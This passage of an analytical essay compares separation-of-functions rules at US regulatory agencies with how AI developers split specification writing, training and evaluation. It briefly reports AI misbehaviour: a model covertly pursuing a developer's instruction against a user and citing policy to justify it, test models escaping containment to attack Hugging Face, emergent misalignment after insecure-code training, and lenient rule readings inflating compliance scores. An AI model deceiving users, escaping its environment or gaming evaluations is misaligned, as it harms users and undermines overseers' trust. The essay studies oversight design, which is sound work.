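Two inquiries reached much the same conclusion. Neither was defending the agency's commissioners, so their evidence is in one respect better than the FCC's complaint about its own constraints. However, Shulman reports no finding that the rule caused the accident, which happened at a plant that already had its license. Disaster investigators also tend to notice whatever kept officials from talking to each other. They have much less reason to look for bad licensing decisions that the rule may have prevented, and such decisions would be hard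 to find anyway.

Shulman gives the best reasons for thinking that the rule did prevent some. Licensing cases often depend on disputes between experts that look evenly balanced on paper. A commissioner who cannot follow the data will be tempted to rely on whoever explains it to him. If that person is the agency lawyer who put one of the experts on the stand, he will stress the strengths of the expert's testimony and pass over its inconsistencies, and nobody else will hear him do it. Courts generally refuse to examine how officials reached their decisions, so an injured party could almost never prove that private advice had changed the outcome. Shulman thought the usual safeguards, such as the duty to decide on the record and review by a court, probably weren't enough.

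He took the loss of expertise just as seriously. An agency has few specialists in a field like nuclear energy, and they are usually the people who studied the license application before the hearing. Understanding a complex process can take years of work on it. Hiring a second group of specialists to advise the commissioners would be expensive and perhaps impossible, because industry paid better. Shulman also noted that the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had judged cases for decades under one of the most severe systems of separation. Their experience shows that an agency can function this way, but gives little indication of how well.

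The inquiries did not bring quick reform. In February 1981, almost two years after the accident, Shulman still described the NRC's approach as very strict.

### Would the same thing happen at an AI developer?

A developer could give a compliance team the final word on whether a model follows its behavior specification, and bar the people who trained that model from privately advising the team. This would avoid most of the problems the FCC complained about, because the 1952 law excluded lawyers and engineers who had no stake in the case, while the developer's rule would exclude only people who do. After nine years under the much stricter law, the FCC asked Congress to keep the narrower exclusion and extend it to first licenses, which is some evidence that an organization can work under such a rule.

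A developer could still repeat the FCC's mistake by accident if it let evaluators report scores but left it to executives to say whether the scores amount to a violation. An evaluator who has read several hundred of the model's comments on beginners' poems will have an opinion about whether its warmth has become flattery, and an executive who has seen a chart and a few examples should want to hear it. If the evaluator may not offer that opinion, the executive has to judge with less information, and someone else has to write up the reasons. The opposite risk is that a busy executive approves every recommendation without reading the evidence. Having the executive read a random sample of the model's replies before approving would address that risk with fewer drawbacks than banning recommendations.

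The FCC's bottlenecks came partly from sending even minor rulings to seven people. A compliance team would have less of this problem because software can run and score many of its tests without anyone making a ruling. If questions of interpretation pile up, the developer can do what Congress did in 1961 and let smaller groups settle the routine ones, without changing who may talk to whom.

The 1946 test may be harder to apply at a developer than it was at the FCC, which had about 1,300 employees, including whole offices of experts who took no part in prosecuting cases. Successive AI models often share training data, reward signals and software, and the same small group may have worked on all of them. If evaluators treat two such models as "factually related", the rule could exclude almost everyone who understands how a particular reward signal behaves. Before adopting a wall, a developer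 should count how many knowledgeable people would be left on the evaluators' side.

The NRC's experience carries over to model evaluation better than the FCC's because nuclear licensing and model evaluation both depend on scarce specialists, and in both fields the people who know a system best have often worked on it. Hiring a second group of training experts for the compliance team would be expensive for the reason Shulman gave: other companies would be bidding for them.

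The NRC's commissioners were responsible for nuclear safety in general as well as for judging individual cases, so a rule meant to keep them impartial as judges also kept them from learning about safety problems. At an AI developer, a compliance team could lose contact with trainers while executives still heard from both. The developer would have the NRC's problem only if its separation also cut off the executives who decide on releases and are responsible for the safety of deployed models. A developer that wanted executives to judge compliance impartially would have to choose between their impartiality and keeping them fully informed, or give the judging to someone else.

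The growth of the NRC's rule is also a warning for AI developers. A ban on private advice about a verdict could become, in practice, a ban on evaluators and trainers talking at all, especially if nobody is sure where the line is. Courts can overturn an agency's decision because of an improper contact, which gives officials a reason to read the rule broadly. Developers probably face the opposite pressure, because no court enforces their internal separation and staff with a release date to meet have a strong reason to ignore it.

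The rule would also be easier for a developer to follow than it was for the NRC. NRC staff could still give commissioners information openly, but they had to notify the other parties and give them a chance to respond. A developer's trainers could put such information in a document that the compliance team and its managers can read. This takes minutes and removes much of the danger Shulman described, because other people can check for anything the trainers left out.

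How much accuracy to give up for speed depends on the decision. Fisher argued that when several well-qualified companies compete for a channel, listeners may be better off with a prompt choice than with the most just one. The same is true when a developer picks between two versions of a model that both follow the specification. It is much less true when the developer is deciding whether a version encourages users' delusions, because a quick wrong answer may hurt people.

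Neither agency could find out how separating commissioners from staff affected the quality of its decisions, because no second group of commissioners decided the same cases under different rules. A developer can make that comparison by giving the same model to two groups of evaluators, letting only one group talk to the trainers, and seeing which group catches more of the faults that users later report.

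## Agencies that moved judging to a separate body

The FCC and the NRC kept the judging in-house and restricted who could talk to the judges. In workplace safety and later in mine safety, Congress had one agency write and enforce the rules and gave the judging to a wholly separate one, much as the 1941 minority had wanted for agencies generally. Lawyers call this arrangement split enforcement.

In 1947, Congress gave the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, a general counsel whom the president appoints separately. The counsel alone decides which cases to prosecute, and the Board judges them. *Administrative Separation of Functions* (Mintz, 1998) treats the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 as the next statute to require a separation this complete. Mintz had worked on the enforcement side, as a Labor Department lawyer for workplace safety,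 from 1970 to 1982.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave rulemaking and enforcement to the Secretary of Labor, who acts through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It gave judging to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent agency with three members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

### From a rule to a decided dispute

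A case against the steelmaker CF&I shows how the system works. The facts come from the Supreme Court's opinion in *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), available on FindLaw.

1. The Secretary issued standards that limited workers' exposure to the cancer-causing emissions of coke ovens and required respirators in some circumstances.
2. An OSHA inspector found that CF&I had given 28 employees respirators that failed a test for tightness. Some of them had been exposed to more than the limit.
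3. The inspector issued a citation with a $10,000 penalty.
4. CF&I contested the citation, which moved the case out of the Labor Department. An administrative law judge who worked for the review commission held a hearing and ruled for the Secretary.
5. A judge's ruling becomes final unless the commission chooses to review it. In this case it did, and in 1986 it threw out the citation.
6. The Secretary appealed to a federal court, as either side may. The court had to accept the commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

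Most citations never reach the fourth step, because employers contest only a small percentage. Congress set up the same system for mines in 1977. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, also in the Labor Department, writes and enforces the rules, and the independent Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission decides disputes.

The 1970 law could have divided the work further. The House of Representatives first passed a bill that had an independent board write the standards, the Secretary enforce them and a commission judge. The Senate gave the first two jobs to the Secretary. Its committee argued that whoever writes the rules should also be responsible "for seeing that they are workable and effective in their day-to-day application", and that Congress could then hold one official accountable for the program. The same argument would favor keeping the people who write a behavior specification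 close to the people who train models on it. But the committee was only making a prediction, and nobody could compare the two arrangements because the House's version never became law.

### The 1986 study

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) commissioned a study of split enforcement in both programs, which could not establish whether it was fairer than the traditional model. ACUS's subsequent recommendation, *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986), called fairness "an unquantifiable and subjective value" and took no position on which structure was better. ACUS also thought that separation inside a single agency had worked satisfactorily on the whole, which, if true, left a separate agency limited room to improve on it.

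The drawbacks were easier to see. The 1941 committee had predicted friction between separate agencies and divided responsibility for policy, and the study found both problems in workplace safety. Congress had not said whether OSHA or the review commission should settle questions of law and policy, so the two agencies clashed unnecessarily and the courts were unsure whose view deserved more weight. By 1987, three federal appeals courts had sided with the Secretary of Labor on this question and three with the commission.

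The Conference made three recommendations:

- When Congress splits enforcement, it should say which agency is responsible for the program and tell courts to look to that agency on law and policy. It should also try to settle in advance who controls litigation and settlements, and how the agencies will resolve disagreements.
- The judging agency should generally have to accept the rule writer's reading of a standard unless that reading is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. As far as practical, the rule writer should tell the public beforehand how it reads its rules.
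- Where existing laws leave responsibilities unclear and the agencies cannot agree, Congress should clarify them.

Mine safety had largely avoided these conflicts, "for a variety of reasons" that the Conference did not list. One probable reason is that the Senate committee behind the 1977 law had said in its report that both the commission and the courts should give weight to the Secretary's interpretations. The committee also had seven years of experience with workplace safety to draw on. The two programs differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the conflict in workplace safety came from Congress's failure to say whose interpretation should prevail, which is easy to fix, rather than from the split itself.

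### Whose reading should prevail

CF&I's case depended on this question. The inspector had cited a rule that required employers to "institute a respiratory protection program". The commission read the rule as requiring only that employers train workers to use respirators. A separate rule required a proper fit, and the commission reasoned that it would be pointless if the first rule already covered fit. The commission also said the inspector had admitted that he might have cited the wrong rule. The Secretary thought the first rule did cover fit. The appeals court found the wording ambiguous and accepted the commission's reading as reasonable, without asking whether the Secretary's was reasonable too.

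In March 1991 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that when both readings are reasonable, courts should prefer the Secretary's. The Court reasoned that the Secretary wrote the rule and is better placed to reconstruct its purpose. The Secretary also enforces the rule, and so sees far more problems than the commission, which sees only contested citations. That makes the Secretary more likely to know how a reading would work in practice. The Court added that Congress wanted one official to be accountable for the program, and that a commission able to substitute its own readings would share in making policy.

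The Court concluded that the commission's role was like that of a court reviewing an agency. The commission finds the facts, applies the rule to them, and rejects the Secretary's reading of the rule only if it is unreasonable or inconsistent with its text.

CF&I objected that Congress had created the commission to protect employers from biased prosecutors, and that bias can affect how a prosecutor reads a rule. The Court agreed that the concern was important but thought that checking the prosecutor's reading for reasonableness addressed it. In the Court's view, letting the commission choose its own reading "might slightly increase" employers' protection but would undermine the Secretary's accountability.

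The Court ruled narrowly, saying that Congress could divide these powers differently in other programs. It did not decide whether the Secretary's reading was reasonable, and sent that question back to the appeals court. About five years after the commission's decision, it was still unsettled whether CF&I had broken the rule.

Later decisions may have weakened the ruling as law. In *New Challenges Loom for OSHA and OSHRC Amid Quorum Issues*, the law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed to two recent Supreme Court cases on agencies' powers that may affect workplace safety enforcement. None of this binds an AI developer, so only the quality of the Court's reasoning matters here.

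### The same dispute at an AI developer

Suppose a behavior specification says, "When a user asks for help with a document, the assistant should point out serious flaws." A user uploads a business plan whose budget leaves out rent and asks the assistant to fix the formatting. The assistant tidies the headings but doesn't mention the rent.

The person who wrote the sentence says the assistant broke the rule, because the rule covers serious flaws anywhere in the document. An evaluator says the rule covers only the part the user asked about. Both readings are reasonable.

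The difference can be large. Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 conversations about documents with a serious flaw in their content. In 600 of them, the user asks about the content, and the assistant points out the flaw in 570. In the other 400, the user asks only about formatting, and the assistant points out the flaw in 40. The evaluator reads the rule as covering only the first 600 conversations, which gives a compliance rate of 95%. The author reads it as covering all 1,000, which gives 610 of 1,000, or 61%.

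If the developer followed *Martin*, it would use the evaluator's counts and the author's reading, so the score would be 61%. Two of the Court's reasons support this result. The author may remember that she wrote the sentence because users had complained about this kind of silence. And if evaluators could choose their own readings, trainers would not know which reading to train toward.

However, the Court's point about experience favors the evaluator. The Secretary knew the most about how the rules worked because the Secretary's inspectors enforced them. At a developer, the evaluator has read 1,000 conversations, while the author may have read none. The evaluator might have noticed that people who want their headings fixed are often annoyed by unrequested criticism of their plans. The author should hear this before she decides what the rule means, but an information wall between them would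 prevent it.

Suppose instead that the evaluator holds the broad reading and the author says the sentence covers only what the user asked about. Under *Martin*, the author's reading still prevails, so the assistant scores 95%. That result suits a developer hoping to release the model next week, and a check for reasonableness won't catch the problem because the narrow reading is reasonable. The Court was worried about harsh readings, but a developer is more likely to adopt lenient ones.

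The timing of an interpretation helps show whether it is honest or just convenient. The Court noted that judges don't defer to interpretations that an agency's lawyers first invent on appeal. It also said that announcing a new interpretation through a citation might not give employers fair notice. Similarly, a developer could give the rule author's interpretation the most weight if she wrote it down before the test. If the question hadn't come up by then, she could answer it without seeing the scores. If she has already seen them, the developer could report the results under both interpretations and clarify the rule's wording for the next test.

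Under split enforcement, the review commission can act only after OSHA has issued a citation. If OSHA overlooks a hazard, or reads its own rule too narrowly to cite anyone, the commission has no case to decide. The arrangement therefore protects employers from an overzealous enforcer but does little for workers when the enforcer is too lax. If an AI developer copied it exactly, its evaluators would judge only the faults that trainers referred to them. That would guard against trainers reporting too many faults, but trainers are more likely to report too few, so evaluators need to be able to choose what to test.

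### A commission without a quorum

A separate judging body also needs enough members to decide cases. The review commission needs two of its three members to decide a case, and it has often had fewer. Two House Democrats, Scott and Adams, wrote to its only remaining member that it had had a vacancy at some point in all but three years since 2003. It had only one member from April 2019 until January 2020. JD Supra's *OSHRC and FMSHRC* reports that the mine safety commission had regained its own quorum only weeks before the review commission lost its quorum.

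The current lapse has lasted much longer. The commission lost its quorum in late April 2023 and its last member in April 2025, when that member's term ended. Jonathan Snare joined on November 3, 2025 and became chairman later that month, but the commission was still one member short of a quorum.

In February 2025, 32 decisions by judges were awaiting review by the commissioners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark*. OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on May 31, 2026* (2026) lists 36. The oldest had reached the commissioners in October 2021. Fourteen of the 36 had arrived before the quorum lapsed, so the commission had been slow even when it had enough members to decide cases. The commission neither added nor removed a case in July 2026, according to OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026*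 (2026).

OSHRC's online list of its latest rulings includes only two by the commissioners after May 2023. One is from November 2024, and the other, from September 2026, merely closed a case that the parties had settled (OSHRC, 2026).

Without commissioners, OSHA could still issue citations and the commission's judges could still decide cases. A spokesperson told Investigate Midwest that the lack of commissioners did not directly affect the judges' work (*Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows*, 2025). The outlet analyzed hundreds of appeals and found that the judges' review time had risen from under 18 months in 2015 to over two years, although their caseload had fallen by more than half. The analysis doesn't show why reviews slowed, but the slowdown began long before the current lapse.

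Without a quorum, only the top level of the commission stopped working, and the harm depended on which cases got stuck there. If no commissioner orders a review, the judge's ruling becomes final and the losing side can go to federal court. But a single commissioner can order a review even when the commission lacks the quorum to finish it. According to the National Law Review, such an order keeps the ruling from becoming final and prevents the losing side from going to court, which benefits a party that wants delay.

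A commission that combines all three jobs can lose its quorum too. The split at least let OSHA keep working while the commissioners could not. But a separate body adds posts to fill, and an administration that dislikes the body can leave them empty. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired a member of the mine safety commission, which put the commission on course to lose its quorum that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). Lawyers expected the loss partly because members must be experts in mine safety and the administration had named no replacements.

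Legal protection for such officials has also weakened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not bar the president from dismissing FTC members without cause. The law firm Hunton expects the reasoning to apply to other multi-member agencies (*Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor, Expanding Presidential Removal Power*).

Judges in a separate agency may still come from the agency whose work they review. Until he joined the commission, Snare was a senior lawyer at the Labor Department, whose citations the commission reviews. The May 2026 docket lists him as not participating in two of the 36 cases, so both empty seats would have to be filled before the commission could decide those two. Mintz quotes the 1941 committee's view that officials' leanings come mainly from "many factors of mind and experience" and have little to do with how the government organizes its agencies.

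An outside evaluator of AI models could run into the same trouble if its funding ended or it lost a few scarce specialists. A developer that needs the evaluator's approval should decide in advance what happens when no verdict comes. If it can release the model anyway, it gains from a stalled evaluator and has little reason to help it recover. If the model has to wait, a corrected version of a faulty model may have to wait too. One answer is to require a verdict for new models but allow rollbacks to an earlier version without one.

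## What AI developers say and how they have organized the work

No statute restricts which of an AI developer's employees may talk to each other, so developers' arrangements show what they choose when separation isn't required. In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it writes its behavior specification, which staff from every department can help draft. Since 2025 it has also repeatedly reorganized the teams that shape and test its models, moving behavior and safety researchers under the managers responsible for research and training. OpenAI's managers know the daily friction between teams better than outsiders do, but they also want to release models quickly, much as the FCC's commissioners wanted fewer restrictions when they complained about their own.

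### A document for people

OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". In software, an interface describes what a component will do, and the implementation is the code that does it. An engineer can rewrite the code without changing the interface as long as the component still does what the interface describes. OpenAI similarly tries to keep details such as the training recipe for a particular behavior out of the document, because the recipe may change while the desired behavior stays the same. OpenAI says it writes the document mainly for employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers.

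In *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), an episode of the OpenAI Podcast, Jason Wolfe, a researcher who helped write the first edition of the Model Spec, said its authors never add something or change the wording just to teach the models better. If OpenAI keeps to that, an author can do much of the work without knowing how training works, such as deciding whether an assistant may tell a kind lie about a beginner's poem and writing the answer so that two readers would apply it the same way.

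Deciding when to add a rule takes more knowledge. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe its models at some point between the present and three months ahead, so that it covers what they already do or what the company has concrete plans to achieve. Suppose an author wants the assistant to state how confident it is in every medical answer. The rule is a reasonable target if trainers have a method that works, but otherwise users will expect something they won't get for a year. The author needs the trainers' forecast, although she could get it from a short memo without understanding the method.

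In the Model Spec, OpenAI also says it intends to train its models to optimize responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. Testing the model's answers can't show whether OpenAI kept this promise, because people may spend a long time with an assistant whether it helps them or is only habit-forming. Checking requires looking at the reward signals used in training, so an information wall between evaluators and training records would leave this promise unchecked.

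OpenAI does not assign the drafting to a separate group. Anyone at the company can comment on the document or propose a change, and people from a range of departments approve the final version. Dozens of employees have contributed text. OpenAI says this is because nobody can keep all the behaviors, the training process and the consequences in their head. It describes much of the writing as translation, in which authors simplify existing work on behavior and safety and make it more consistent. It also reports that contributors often reach real consensus once they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to disagree about them.

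OpenAI's open drafting is close to how agencies make rules, since officials writing a rule may consult anyone on the staff. OpenAI's experience is decent evidence that open drafting can work at a company with many specialists. But the company offers no comparison with a smaller group of authors who take expert advice, so its account can't show that open drafting produces better rules. Having dozens of authors also creates a problem that the Supreme Court did not face in *Martin*, where it preferred the rule writer's reading partly because one official was accountable for the program. When an evaluator asks what a sentence in the Model Spec means, several authors may remember it differently, so someone needs the authority to answer.

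### When training changes first

Wolfe said that hundreds of researchers work on behavior and safety training, and that they often change how they train the models before anyone edits the Model Spec. Its writers then make sure that it accurately describes what the company intends.

Some of the text does reach the models directly. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches a model certain written policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. Wolfe said that some of these policies come from the language of the Model Spec, and that some of the Spec's language comes from the policies. He also said that models that reason before answering generally follow the Spec better, partly because of this training and partly because they are smarter.

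So even if the authors don't choose their words to train the model, trainers use some of those words in training. An author who rewrites a sentence for clarity could accidentally change a model's behavior if trainers later build a policy on the new version. Wolfe did not say how often that happens. The possibility weakens the case for letting authors work without any contact with trainers, even at a company that thinks of its specification as an interface.

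Wolfe said that when an answer contradicts the Model Spec, staff first ask whether the answer is good or bad. If they think it is good, they may change the rule, though in most cases they would probably change the training. It matters who makes that judgment, because people who have spent months on a model will more readily see its answers as good than others will.

Changing the rules also complicates compliance scores. OpenAI published a chart of how well its successive models comply with each section of the Model Spec. It believes the scores rose mostly because the models improved broadly, and in small part because it judged older models by newer policies. In an invented example, an old model passes 80 of 100 tests under the rules in force at its release. OpenAI then rewrites some rules, and the model fails six tests it used to pass. Its score falls to 74, although the model has not changed.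 OpenAI could measure this effect by scoring each model against both the current edition of the Model Spec and the one in force when the model came out.

### Two rules that changed after the models did

The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard problem that requires calculation. A language model produces text piece by piece, so it cannot base an answer on working it has not yet written. OpenAI now says that its models naturally learn to show their work first through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. It describes the advice as one of the policies that made up for models' limited intelligence, and says the need for such policies is shrinking.

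An author who understood reinforcement learning might have predicted that the advice would become unnecessary, but it is easier to test a new model on hard problems with and without the advice and compare the results. Noticing late would also have done little harm, because the outdated advice told models to do what they were already doing.

The rule about confidential instructions caused a more serious problem. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models give the models instructions that users do not see. Earlier editions of the Model Spec treated these instructions as confidential by default, because a company may regard them as its property and a customer service bot should not reveal them to anyone who asks. The models were also supposed to follow these instructions. Wolfe said that in controlled tests, though not in released products, a model might try to covertly pursue a developer's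 instruction that conflicted with the user's request.

Suppose an airline tells its booking assistant to sell flexible tickets, and a customer asks for the cheapest fare. The assistant has to follow one rule to promote the flexible ticket and another not to reveal why. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but an assistant trying to follow both may let the customer believe that the flexible ticket is the cheapest. OpenAI has since removed most of the exceptions to honesty, and the Model Spec now ranks honesty above confidentiality.

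Wolfe said this surprised him most. The writers had worked hard on these policies and thought they had already found the conflicts between them, but they missed this one until a model's behavior exposed it. The model also justified its behavior by citing those policies. This is good evidence that writers need to get test results quickly. It is weaker evidence that they need to understand training, since Wolfe attributed the failure to a clash between two rules. He did not say whether the training method contributed. It may have, because a model trained to reason about policies might be better at finding a justification in them.

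Wolfe helps write the Model Spec, works on the tests of whether models comply with it, and researches strategic deception by models. Combining these jobs is an efficient way to get test results to someone who writes the rules. But someone who helped write a rule then also helps decide how to test it, and may not notice a reading of the rule that he never had in mind.

### Anthropic trains on its document

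Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses the document in training, so its wording is part of the training method. Wolfe, who works for a competitor, said he reads the document as much more of an "implementation artifact" than the Model Spec is. In his view, its purpose is to teach Claude about its identity and how it should relate to the world, its training and Anthropic. He thought the two companies' documents would lead to the same behavior in most cases.

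Anthropic warns in its constitution that training a model on a narrow rule can have broad effects. Suppose a developer trains a model to comment only on the part of a document that the user asked about. The model might learn only that, or it might also learn that pointing out trouble is somebody else's job. It might then say nothing when a user asks for help with the grammar of an email that mentions the user's chest pains. Someone who wrote the rule while thinking only about documents would have seen nothing wrong with it.

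If Anthropic is right, people who write text for training need to know how models generalize, and separating them from trainers would be a real loss. The comparison with agency rulemaking would also be less useful, because employers read a new respirator rule and decide how to respond, while training on a rule may change how a model behaves in situations the rule never mentioned. Anthropic's warning is one developer's judgment about its own models, and experiments on the wording of training text are better evidence of how large the effects are.

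Wolfe thought both kinds of document could be valuable. He said that even if a model seemed to have all the right values, he would want something like the Model Spec to check whether the training had generalized as intended. A separate document is useful for this because, if a developer trains and tests with the same text, a model that has perfectly learned a badly drafted rule will get a perfect score. But two documents can come to differ over time, and a model may then fail a test only because its training text was worded differently.

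The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than the terms "interface" and "implementation" make it seem, because OpenAI's trainers also use policies drawn from the Model Spec. For separation, the important difference is how much of a text the trainers use. An author who writes only for human readers needs the trainers' forecasts and the evaluators' findings, while one whose sentences go into training needs to know how similar sentences affected earlier models.

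### Behavior researchers join the trainers

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's Model Behavior team, started the Model Spec project in 2024 with OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. Her team shaped the personality of OpenAI's models and worked on reducing sycophancy. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* reported that in August 2025, about four months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the team's roughly 14 researchers would join the larger Post Training group. The team would report to Post Training's head, Max Schwarzer, and Jang left the team to start a new research group.

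The move put researchers who studied how the assistant should treat people under the manager responsible for training it. People across the company still contribute to the Model Spec, including Wolfe, who is on the Alignment team, so Post Training does not have sole charge of it.

OpenAI's job advertisements suggest that the work is now closely integrated. An undated advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* on the Personality & Model Behavior team lists the job under post-training. The team researches how to shape models' personalities and builds the results into ChatGPT. Another undated advertisement, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, describes a team that decides what the next generation of agents should be able to do, builds the training signal to teach those abilities, and runs the experiments.

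That second team sets a goal, trains toward it and does at least some of the measuring. Its goals are mostly skills such as coding and operating a computer, where wrong results are fairly easy to recognize, but they also include factuality and following instructions, which overlap with the Model Spec. Job advertisements simplify, and other teams may well check the results. Still, the advertisements suggest that OpenAI thinks combining these roles appeals to the researchers it wants to hire.

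### Safety teams move under research

In July 2026 Zeff of WIRED reported a larger reorganization. Chen had told staff that OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. That same week OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and said the model showed concerning forms of misbehavior compared with earlier models.

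Chen gave speed as the reason in his memo. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Zeff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

A safety team that first sees a model when it is finished can only approve it or object, and an objection is hard to act on when the release is days away. A team that is involved from the start may get a bad reward signal changed before the model learns from it. The safety team can take part early without sharing a boss with the training team, as long as it has access to the work and someone listens to it. A shared boss can settle disagreements between the teams quickly, but she can also settle them in favor of the release date.

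The technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* that, according to critics, a safety team inside research has less independence, and less leverage to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. TNW said this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead. The newsletter aidatumpoint noted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Chen, and argued that the change moved safety staff further from decisions about how fast to release models.

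Chen promised safety staff a more direct role, and aidatumpoint predicted a more distant one. An organization chart can't show who is right, but it would help to have records of how often safety staff asked for a delay, and how often they got one, in the months before and after the change.

Even before the merger, OpenAI did not cleanly separate the people who shaped its models from those who tested them. TNW reported that Heidecke's work covered alignment, rule-based reward systems and tests for dangerous capabilities, so his staff did both. In July OpenAI changed the reporting line above them. Nobody has reported an information wall between safety and research before then, so the merger is not evidence of what such a wall would cost. The merger is more like FERC's 1984 decision to put trial lawyers and opinion writers under the same supervisors, except that FERC kept the wall between the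 two groups.

Some critics also see the change as part of a pattern. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the seven members of another team to other jobs early in 2026. The pattern is real but only partly concerns who judges models, since those seven, for instance, worked on promoting the company's mission.

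### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, such as through biology or hacking. This differs from testing whether a model follows the Model Spec, but it raises the same question about who should judge. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relayed the report, said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that the company had described this as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public.

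An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the main claim, telling TNW, Engadget and others that the company had not disbanded the team. According to the statement, which also appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement have their own research leaders, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its own article. In both accounts, different leaders handle different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team.

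TNW's article was largely critical, but it gave the best argument for spreading the work out. A central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", because the people writing the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Specialists who sit with the engineers can get a problem fixed. The argument against spreading the work out is that no single team sees all the risks together, and regulators and staff have nobody to hold responsible if OpenAI overlooks a danger.

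Two events seem to count against the critics. While the Preparedness team still existed by all accounts, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TNW reported that the breakout went unnoticed for months, but keeping models contained during tests may not have been the team's job. In early August, after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because it had found that the model's hacking abilities reached a level the company calls critical. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made that decision, so the credit may belong to people whose jobs had not changed.

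The team may not have made the final decisions anyway. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had put all safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. If that committee still judges the evidence, the reported change affected the people who gather the evidence more than it affected the committee. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the committee in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

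### How much weight to give management's reasons

OpenAI loses money from its own delays and can organize itself however it likes, so it has some reason to get this right, and its decision to merge teams is evidence that keeping them apart was hurting it. The decision is poor evidence about whether the merger was worthwhile overall, because OpenAI gets the revenue when a faulty model comes out on time, while users bear much of the harm. Its managers could describe the friction accurately and still merge teams too readily. The FCC's 1961 complaint was more believable because the commissioners also asked for some stricter limits. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is probably the fellowship it launched in April 2026 for outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company, but TNW does not describe them as having any say over releases.

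A company can also lose expertise when it reorganizes. Axios listed Heidecke, Agarwal, chief futurist Joshua Achiam and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar among the recent departures from OpenAI. People who have resigned usually can't answer even the written questions that staff behind an information wall still could. Nobody has shown that the mergers caused these departures, and Zeff quoted no explanation from Heidecke.

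David Robinson, another departing safety lead, criticized how OpenAI learns from its mistakes. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reported that he had overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models and improving the safeguards as problems appear, because he thinks it guarantees periodic failures. Wolfe had described the same practice as a source of improvements to the Model Spec. Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where layers of safeguards keep one person's error from causing a disaster. Reporting lines, which he was not writing about, affect how well such layers work. Two teams under one executive can catch each other's mistakes, but a deadline that puts pressure on the executive will probably affect both teams.

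In terms of the earlier worked example, Chen's reasons concern how long repairs take, while the critics' replies concern how many known faults a team will ignore. If a merger cut the repair time of the separate team with access from 15 days to 5 and changed nothing else, the expected harm per fault would fall from 29.4 to 21.4. The merger would still reduce harm if the share of spotted faults that the team ignored rose from 5%, as long as it stayed below about 16%. OpenAI could estimate repair times from its own records. Ignored faults would be harder to count, since someone would have to search old test results for problems that staff saw and never reported.

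## Experiments on whether specification writers need to understand training

If Anthropic is right that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects, an author could write a sensible sentence and help to produce a badly behaved model. Three kinds of knowledge might prevent this:

- how training works in detail, such as why rewarding one behavior changes others
- what the trained model does, which an author can learn from test results
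- which fixes are feasible, such as whether trainers can correct a fault in the next version

A memo can give specification writers test results and a trainer's forecast, but understanding training in detail takes years. Separating writers from trainers would therefore do the most harm if writers turned out to need that understanding.

### Permission to cheat

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated areas. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

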